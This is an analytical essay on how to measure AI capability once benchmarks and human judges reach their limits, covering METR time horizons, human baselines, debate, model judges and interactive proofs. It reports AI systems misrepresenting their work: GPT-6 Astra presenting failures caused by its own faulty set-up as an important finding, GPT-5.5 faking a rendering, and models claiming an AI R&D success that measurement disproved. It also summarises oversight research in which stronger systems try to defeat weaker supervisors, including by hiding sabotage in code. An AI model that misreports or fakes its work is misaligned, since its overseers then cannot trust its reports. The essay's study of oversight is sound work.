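Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 to be as hard as research. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after launching it.

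Item response theory gives a rough idea of what the tier can no longer measure. If all its problems were equally hard and had a sharpness of 1.5, the rise from 5% to 97.6% would mean a gain in ability of about 4.4 units. A second gain of the same size would raise the score from 97.6% to 99.997%, too small a change to detect on a test of this length. The real problems vary in difficulty, so the exact figures would differ, but the scores would still flatten.

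When researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one, they can't place the new scores on the old scale. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU but nobody can say by how much. One way to reconnect the scores is to combine many benchmarks in a single index. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. These scores rank the models, although the top two swap places if only software engineering counts. It is much less clear whether each two-point gap represents the same difference in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has nothing like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter,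 because every benchmark measures something related to capability rather than capability itself.

### Faults in human baselines

Machine learning researchers conventionally call a problem solved once the best system beats a human baseline, according to Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. A carelessly set baseline can therefore make a machine look superhuman too early.

By the time Declerck and colleagues studied SuperGLUE, the best systems had overtaken people on six of its ten tasks, but on almost every task the people had answered only a small part of the test. On a task of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total, and scored 89.0%. The best system listed scored 92.4%. With a sample that small, the human score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone could account for most of the machine's lead.

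The scoring also differed from task to task. Most tasks used the majority vote of several people, but one averaged individual scores. In SQuAD1.1, a reading test, the researchers compared one person's answer with those of two or more others, which probably made people look worse than they were. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some task creators did not report it. The lowest rate went to workers on a reading task where machines later outscored people by a wide margin. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay was one of the reasons, which is plausible but untested.

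Researchers have continued to make such mistakes. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and others that found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and machines, and missing estimates of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues proposed a checklist of what researchers should report, including who the people were and how they were recruited and paid. Following it would make claims of superhuman performance easier to trust, but a machine still could not score above 100%, so it could lead a human baseline of 89% by at most 11 points, however accurately that baseline was measured.

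### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models in human working time instead of percentages, because working time has no obvious maximum. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

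METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is essentially the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and models usually work several times faster. The 50% applies to tasks of a given length as a group, and the chance of success on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another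 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

How long a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

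METR's scale has no upper limit, but its tasks only go up to a certain difficulty. The estimates for successive models become less precise, just as the imaginary exam did. The first three estimates in the table come from METR (2026), which enlarged its task suite in January, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
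|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

Cotra, who works at METR, says that the suite had only 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

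METR published a new suite with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026. In the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time, doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

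The new suite raises the ceiling, but most of its human times are estimates. Even in the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable any of them is, unless the estimates are more biased for long tasks than for short ones.

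METR could hire people to do the long tasks, but the measurements would come too late. If a 40-hour horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 hours after two. A 4,000-hour task is roughly two years of full-time work, so a person who started one today would finish after the horizon had grown a hundredfold.

It is also doubtful whether very long tasks are single tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting months similarly consist of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, a machine that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Another METR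 researcher has proposed rating tasks by the time a large team would need, which accounts for division of labour but is even more expensive to measure.

Some tasks have no human completion time to measure because no human has completed them. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 when AI solved it in November 2026, in the proof that Williams reported. Those years show only that the task required more effort than people had put in. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could complete human tasks of any length. A far more intelligent machine would also have an infinite horizon, so the measure could not distinguish between them.

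The tasks METR can time and mark automatically may also be unusually favourable to machines. The November update therefore included work that requires judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's employees considered none of the models' designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data on how OpenAI and Google use their models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a machine could have a horizon of years on well-specified software and be of little use on an ordinary, badly explained assignment.

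### A scale for the whole human population

Romero and colleagues propose a more general scale. They would describe every question by the share of all living people who could answer it, so that scores on different tests would be comparable. A question's level is

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that only one in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. The proposal has separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, which suits machines that are strong in some and weak in others.

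Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how one would score. They gave each model a question, the success rate of a group that had attempted it, and descriptions of that group and of the larger population. The questions came from five sources, including PISA and TIMSS (international school assessments) and ICAR (a public collection of reasoning tests).

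To check the method, Romero and colleagues had the models predict the success rate of a test's whole sample from the success rate of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, whereas using the subgroup's own rate would have given an average error of about 7 points. On TIMSS the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own rates. Judged by correlation, the language models made the estimates worse on TIMSS, the test whose participants came from the widest range of countries, which is worrying for a method meant to cover the world. Romero and colleagues consider this a limitation that better models could overcome, and they acknowledge that the models have Western biases.

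The scales still need work. Romero and colleagues had expected a base of about 10 for every scale, but estimated about 32 for handling large volumes of material, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. A base of 1 means that the questions rated hardest were no harder for people than those rated easiest, so the comprehension scale does not yet measure difficulty.

### Whether such scales can continue past the last human

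On a scale with base 10, a question that exactly one of eight billion people can answer is at level 9.9. Only one person in a trillion could answer a question at level 12. There are not a trillion people, so nobody can check by observation whether the level the formula gives is right. A machine that could answer such questions would again rank first, with no measure of how far it was ahead of second place.

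Romero and colleagues have a good reply to the general complaint that a human unit can measure only humans. They note that people could use the length of the average human foot to measure other objects, and that engineers now apply horsepower, which James Watt introduced to compare engines with horses, to engines stronger than any horse.

Ability, unlike horsepower, has no rule for combining units, so "twice as able as the best human" has no definite meaning. Two equal horses can lift twice the weight of one in the same time, so an engine of 10,000 horsepower does the work of 10,000 horses. But two people who can each answer questions at level 3 generally cannot answer questions at level 6 by working together, and ten thousand average chess players who vote on each move do not become ten thousand times as good as one.

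Some narrow abilities have a natural unit. Romero and colleagues give the example of measuring short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers somebody can remember. This scale continues past the best human without extrapolation, and examiners can mark a list of any length. But a count of remembered numbers cannot be compared with a level of reasoning, and the human population was supposed to provide the common unit for such comparisons.

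For broader abilities, researchers would have to assume that the curve they observed among humans keeps the same shape at higher levels. Fithian's reanalysis shows why this assumption is risky. Anyone who had seen only tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would have concluded that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, and would have been badly wrong about five-hour tasks. Many of the questions behind the population scales also come from tests for schoolchildren, so the data start a long way from the top.

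Researchers could instead extend the scale with machines. If a weaker and a stronger system both attempt the same questions, item response theory can estimate the difficulty of questions that no person can answer. Even harder questions can then link the stronger system to its successor. Romero and colleagues prefer a human reference because the population of AI models changes so quickly. A chain of machines could still rank systems well above the human range, but only if someone could tell which answers were correct.

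## How well people can judge answers better than their own

When no answer key exists, somebody has to read the answers and decide which are right. That makes the judge a measuring instrument, and a judge who knows less than the candidate is not a sensitive one. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with the one they would have given themselves. If the judge is right on a share j of the questions, the candidate is right on a share c, and their mistakes are independent, the candidate's expected mark is

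mark = jc + (1 − j)(1 − c).

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions that both get wrong, where the candidate earns a mark for a wrong answer.

| Judge's own accuracy | Mark for a candidate who guesses | Mark for a candidate who is right 80% of the time | Mark for a perfect candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 74% | 90% |
| 70% | 50% | 62% | 70% |
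| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 38% | 30% |

A judge who is right 70% of the time shrinks the 50-point difference between a guesser and a perfect candidate to 20 points. A judge who is right half the time gives everyone the same mark. On questions where the judge holds a popular misconception, and so is usually wrong, better candidates get lower marks. In every case, a candidate with exactly the judge's opinions would score 100%.

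Real judges can do better than this when candidates explain their answers, because a good argument may change the judge's mind. But a bad argument that sounds good may also change it.

### People judging people

In a manuscript called *The Cassandra Quandary*, the psychologists David Dunning and Jeremy Cone argued that people are better at recognising someone who knows less than they do than someone who knows more. People notice a less knowledgeable person's mistakes because they understand the points involved. But when a more knowledgeable person disagrees with them on a point where they are mistaken, they count the disagreement as that person's error.

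Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, measured how much a judge's own knowledge matters. They gave students a grammar test, and some weeks later asked students from the top and bottom quarters to grade five of their peers' tests. The grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. These figures are rough because only 36 students did the grading, but even the weak students' grades partly tracked the true scores.

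Ratings can also fall as ability rises. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) gave an intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers at multinational companies. An average of about eight colleagues rated each manager's leadership. After the researchers allowed for personality, age, sex, company and country, the ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then declined. Simonton had predicted in 1985 that the best-rated leaders would be about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above their group's average, partly because followers struggle to understand someone much more intelligent than they are. The observed peak was close to this prediction.

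The study measured how colleagues saw the managers, not whether the managers made good decisions. Perhaps the most intelligent managers really did lead less well. A sample of 379 also contains few people with very high scores, so the decline is harder to measure than the rise.

The same curve probably would not apply to machines. A machine can explain itself at whatever level and as many times as the listener needs, which removes much of the reason for the managers' decline. Developers also train language models on human preferences, so the models learn to give answers that people like. A superior machine might therefore get excellent ratings from people who cannot tell whether it is right. Dunning and Cone's argument applies more directly to machines, because it depends only on what the judge does not know.

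The position paper *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further. It assumes, without testing, that once a model is smarter than people, human experts cannot identify the flaws in its answers or reliably tell which of two answers is better. This is probably too strong as a general rule. The weak students' grades were poor but better than nothing, and researchers can sometimes combine poor judgments into a useful result.

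### What agreement between people reveals

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) showed how people who make mistakes can establish that a machine is more accurate than they are. The method applies to tasks where each answer is one of a few labels, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. It needs no answer key and uses only how often the people labelling the examples agree with one another and with the machine.

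The method starts by limiting how accurate the people can be. Two annotators who both give the right answer must agree, so they agree at least as often as both are right. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, both are right with probability p². Therefore

p² ≤ agreement rate, so p ≤ √(agreement rate).

If two equally accurate annotators agree on 81% of the examples, each can be right on at most 90%. If their accuracy differs, the limit on their average accuracy can be slightly higher. For example, an annotator who was always right and one who was right 81% of the time would also agree on 81% of the examples, but their average accuracy would be 90.5%. The formula by Xu and colleagues allows for this by averaging the agreement over all pairs of annotators, including each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. If different annotators agree 81% of the time,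 the formula limits average accuracy to 95.1% for two annotators and 91.0% for ten, and the limit approaches 90% as the panel grows.

People tend to find the same questions hard, so their errors are rarely independent. The limit still holds, because annotators who are right on the same questions are both right more often than p², which raises their agreement and makes the limit looser. At worst, people who share every mistake always agree, and the formula gives a limit of 100% on their accuracy.

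The other half of the method finds a minimum for the machine's accuracy by comparing its answers with the annotators' combined answers, such as their majority vote. The machine and the majority agree when both are right and when the machine repeats the majority's mistake. If, on the questions the majority gets wrong, the machine is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake, then its accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority. If this minimum is above the upper limit on human accuracy, the machine is more accurate than the average annotator.

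This part of the argument can fail if the machine makes the same errors as people. For example, a test might have 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 900 of them, each person has a 95% chance of being right. The other 100 involve a popular misconception, and each person has only a 45% chance. The average person is right on 90% of all the questions. Two people agree on 86.5% of the questions, so for a large panel the limit on human accuracy is √0.865, or 93.0%. The majority of a very large panel gets the 900 ordinary questions right and the other 100 wrong. The table shows how three imaginary machines would do.

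| Machine | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Does the method certify it as better than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 873 ordinary questions, shares the misconception every time | 87.3% | 97.3% | Yes |
| Right on 880 ordinary questions and 90 of the others | 97.0% | 89.0% | No |
| Right on every question | 100% | 90.0% | No |

The method certifies a machine that is worse than the average person, because the machine violates the assumption about repeated mistakes. The other two machines satisfy the assumption, but the method still cannot certify them. Xu and colleagues do not promise that it will find every superior machine, so its failure to certify these two is not an error in their mathematics. But the method is limited, because a machine that never repeats the majority's mistakes cannot agree with the majority more often than the majority is right, however much better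 the machine becomes.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. For each task, they generated 100 images, each containing 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and asked ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape. The workers were right about 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes. A worker was slightly more likely to be right when another worker was, as the researchers had assumed, and the models usually found the correct answer when the workers had not. The stronger of the two models passed the test for colours with more than four workers on the panel, and for shapes with more than six.

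They then applied the method to language tasks that have no independent answer key. One task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On 10,000 pairs, the estimated limit on the average annotator's accuracy was 87.9%, while a model called SemBERT agreed with the combined human answer 91.9% of the time. Because the sample was large, the calculated confidence that SemBERT was better was 99.99%. On 1,821 sentences from film reviews, a model called StructBERT scored 97.1% against a human limit of 93.9%, but the smaller sample reduced the confidence to 62%. When the labels ran from very negative to very positive in five steps, the best model scored 59.1%, below the human limit of 66.0%, so the method could not show that any model was better than the average annotator.

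A machine trained on human answers may give better answers than the people who supplied them. Xu and colleagues cite Goldberg's 1970 finding that a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions can outperform those experts on new cases. Such a model can learn the experts' general approach without their random errors. But it can still learn a mistake that nearly all of them make, and the language models that Xu and colleagues certified may have done so. The 99.99% figure accounts for chance in the sample but not for this possibility.

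The researchers recommend collecting a few true answers to check the assumptions. This is good advice for counting shapes, but examiners can't follow it when no person can answer the question.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Researchers can also try to help each judge, rather than combine the opinions of many. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or weaker AI system picks the winner. Huang and colleagues describe the human as setting the rules and making the final choice. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. A judge who could not have found a flaw alone may still recognise it once the opposing system points it out. The method is related to interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak checker questions a more powerful system.

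Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) provided some of the first encouraging evidence in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about long stories, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote from it to the judge, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. For language model judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

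But the judges in this experiment were weaker only because they had not read the story, which anyone who could read English could have done in an hour. A judge who cannot follow an argument is much worse off, because a genuine quotation does not help someone who cannot understand it.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge was a weaker model and no text was hidden from it. Debate still worked better than having a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but it helped much less reliably when they were only more capable.

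In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the gap in ability between a supervisor and a stronger system affects supervision. They treated supervision as a contest in which the stronger system tries to get past the supervisor, and measured the gap with Elo ratings, which predict results between players from their past wins and losses. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win about ten contests for every one it loses. At that gap, they estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% when the supervisor had to find sabotage hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. Success became less likely as the gap widened further.

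A judge who tossed a coin between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the estimate for debate, though by far the best of the four, suggests that the debate itself helped little. Engels and colleagues fitted their curves to models that are now old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

They also considered a chain, in which people supervise a slightly stronger system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. This keeps the gap between supervisor and system small at each link, but every link has to work. If each of ten links works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 35% of the time. Adding links makes each one easier but gives the chain more places to fail, so the best number of links depends on how quickly the success rate falls as the gap widens.

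### Machines judging machines

AI systems could also do the judging. They are cheap to run, they can read far more than people, and a model as capable as the candidate should be able to follow its arguments. The main danger is that the judge and the candidate make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. The researchers therefore measured how far the models agreed beyond what their accuracy would predict:

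similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, suppose two models are each right on 90% of a set of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The similarity is 0 if they agree no more than expected and 1 if they always agree.

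Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. They also found that different models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. If this trend continues, model judges will become less independent as people become less able to check them.

Using a larger panel of models does not solve this. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then n judges are worth only

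n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty judges are worth about 1.9, and no number of extra judges could bring the panel to more than 2. Such a panel might vote 20 to 0 for a wrong answer, and people who saw only the vote would find it very convincing.

A model may also favour its own work, a bias researchers call self-preference. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. But a model that always ranks its own answer first is not biased if its answer is the best. To detect the bias, researchers need another way to tell which answer is better, and they may not have one for work far above the human level.

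Some AI work looks good until someone inspects it closely. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, and people compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a project for which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, an image that is supposed to come from a 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to catch this. The article argues that an AI judge has the same limits as the AI workers it grades. A judge that could not build the object properly might not know how to check it either.

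Examiners do not need a judge when an experiment can measure how good an answer is. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and the measured improvement showed that such claims were false. Without such a measurement, a competent reader would have had to judge the models' report.

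### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI tried to ensure that competent readers judged the answers by testing models on work its own staff do regularly. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch assessed the results by the standards it applies to employees. Each task had a list of requirements, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

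The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met the easier requirements, so this does not mean that they did 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the answers so severely that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who checked the set-up would have rejected this finding, but it might have interested someone who read only the conclusion.

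Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. This leaves the tasks that are still difficult for models, so the score understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

In a further round in November, Hong found that no model met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though they are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

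These results are good evidence that the best public models were still below human level at some ordinary professional work in late 2026. The tasks come from one small organisation whose staff both set the standard and did the grading, so a preference for their own style may have lowered the models' marks. That preference could affect how they graded a cluttered graph, but it does not explain why a model treated a result of its own faulty set-up as a discovery.

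Epoch's graders could find such faults because they were better at the work than the models. The models were worse judges, and rated their own output above human work that Epoch considered better. If the models had done the grading, they could have passed work that Epoch's staff would have sent back.

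## Problems that people can check but cannot solve

Examiners can mark work they could never do themselves if checking an answer takes much less skill than finding one. Factoring is the standard example. Splitting 8,633 into 89 and 97 is merely tedious, but the gap between finding and checking widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 309-digit primes by the school method takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit product of two primes with computing work equal to about 2,700 years on one processor core. By the usual formula for their method, recovering the two 309-digit primes from their 617-digit product would take roughly 200 billion times as much work.

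### What a correct answer proves

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where, whenever the answer is yes, there is a reasonably short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, so doubling the length might multiply the time by 4 or 8. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and a million?" is in NP because the factor is the evidence. Another example is whether a school can fit its lessons into 30 periods a week without needing any teacher in two rooms at once. A timetable that works would be the evidence, but if none exists, there may be no short proof of that.

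Suppose a machine factors a 617-digit number that a stranger made. Unless somebody leaked the primes, the machine has a method or an amount of computing power that others lack, but examiners cannot tell which from the answer alone. A large enough quantum computer could factor the number with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and nobody would call that computer intelligent. Examiners can rule out some explanations by limiting the hardware and the time. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the example of factoring certain large integers within a time limit, which mathematicians believe would take a general mathematical breakthrough. Even then, a few successes would not prove that the method always works.

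A factoring test has no obvious ceiling, because examiners can always use longer numbers. They could rank machines far above the human range by the longest number each one factors in a day on the same hardware. But this ranking would measure only factoring, and the machine that came first might be unable to do other tasks, such as planning a holiday.

Such problems are also usually considered hard because people have failed to solve them, not because anyone has proved that they are hard. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at each company to mathematical flaws that had always existed in some of the encryption now used on the internet. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, which relies on the difficulty of factoring 617-digit numbers. Still, a problem that has defeated everyone for decades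 can have a shortcut. The first machine to find it has done something remarkable, but once somebody publishes it, any machine that can follow instructions will pass the test.

### Convincing an examiner who cannot follow the proof

Some claims have no obvious short piece of evidence that an examiner could check. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one can give exactly the other's list of lines. A claim that two graphs are isomorphic is easy to check when it comes with the renumbering. If the claim is that they are not isomorphic, every renumbering must fail, and 60 dots can be renumbered in about 10^82 ways. Good programs avoid trying most of these, but an examiner can test the claim without such a program.

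Suppose graph A is a ring of six dots and graph B is two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at every dot, so counting dots and lines does not tell them apart. A machine claims that the graphs are not isomorphic. The examiner tests this claim as follows.

1. The examiner secretly tosses a coin and picks A for heads or B for tails.
2. The examiner renumbers the dots of that graph at random and shows the machine only the new list of lines. Suppose the coin lands tails and the list is 1–4, 1–6, 4–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5.
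3. The machine names the graph that the list came from. Dots 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, and a ring of six contains no triangles, so the machine answers B.
4. The examiner compares this with the coin, then starts again with a new toss.

If the graphs really differ, a capable machine gets every round right. If the claim is false, and both graphs are rings of six with different numbering, a randomly renumbered copy of one looks exactly like a randomly renumbered copy of the other. The list then contains no information about the coin, so even a machine with unlimited computing power can only guess. Its chance of getting every round right halves with each round, to 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a billion after thirty. An examiner who sees thirty correct answers can therefore be almost certain that the graphs differ, without learning how the machine tells them apart. A colour-blind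 person could similarly test a friend's claim that two socks are different colours, by holding the socks behind their back, sometimes swapping them, and asking the friend whether they were swapped.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such interactive proofs in 1985. A weak but honest examiner questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the examiner of a true claim, and no prover may be able to convince the examiner of a false one, except with a small probability. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by others, proved exactly how far the method reaches:

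IP = PSPACE.

IP is the class of questions for which an interactive proof exists. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The two classes are the same, so an examiner with little computing power can confirm the results of calculations that would take longer than the age of the universe.

One such claim is that White can force a win at chess on a board of n by n squares. (The claim is in PSPACE if the rules declare a draw after a number of moves that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.) It means that White has a first move after which, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. If Black has 30 possible replies at each of 40 turns, a written list would have to cover 30^40, or about 10^59, lines of play. An examiner who plays Black and loses learns only that White won that game.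 By Shamir's theorem, a prover could convince the examiner of the whole claim in a conversation of manageable length.

The proof turns the claim into a statement about the value of a huge formula. The prover describes parts of the formula as polynomials, which are expressions such as x² or 3x − 2. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few values of x. These two agree only when x is 1 or 2. A lying prover has to send a wrong polynomial at some stage, and the examiner then asks about a random value of x. If there are a billion possible values and the highest power of x is 10, a wrong polynomial matches the right one at 10 values at most, so the examiner has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of missing the lie. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false statement, about a simpler formula. Eventually the formula is so simple that the examiner can calculate its value alone.

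The method works only for claims that can be stated formally, such as the claim that White can force a win in chess. An honest prover may also need enormous computing power, because answering the examiner's questions generally involves adding up results over an astronomical number of cases, including games full of absurd moves. Even a machine that had found an elegant reason why White must win might be unable to do that sum. The debates in the previous section are meant to provide a similar benefit using arguments in ordinary language, but without the mathematical guarantee.

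### The reversed exam

*Measuring ASI*, an essay from February 2026, suggests testing for superintelligence by having the machine write an exam for people. The questions must be too hard for human experts, even those using search engines, spreadsheets and other AI models. The machine must have the answer key, and the answers must be easy to understand and verify once revealed. The essay calls any agent that can write such a test "obviously an ASI".

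A laptop could pass the test as it stands by multiplying two long primes and asking people for the factors. A reader of a follow-up post, *What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026), thought of asking people to invert a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text and very hard to turn back into it. In both cases the machine knows more than the people taking the exam only because it started with the answer and made the question from it.

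The essay's author soon added a rule that the machine must be able to solve its own test without the key. A model cannot forget the key on request, so examiners would have to give the questions to a fresh copy or, as one reader proposed, to a different AI. A fresh copy is the weaker safeguard because two copies given the same instructions may well invent the same secret, so the second could guess the first one's secret. Another reader suggested giving the machine a 617-digit number to factor. This works if the machine had no part in making the number, but then the machine is no longer setting its own test.

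Another commenter on the follow-up post objected that people can also construct problems with simple solutions that are very hard to find. The example was a set of questions that examiners at Moscow State University used in the Soviet period to keep out Jewish applicants. The examiners did not have to be cleverer than the applicants, because they already knew the solutions. The post's author replied that experts with computers are much harder to defeat than applicants under pressure in an oral exam. That is true, but it makes the exam expensive to run, because the only way to establish that experts cannot answer a question is to have many of them try.

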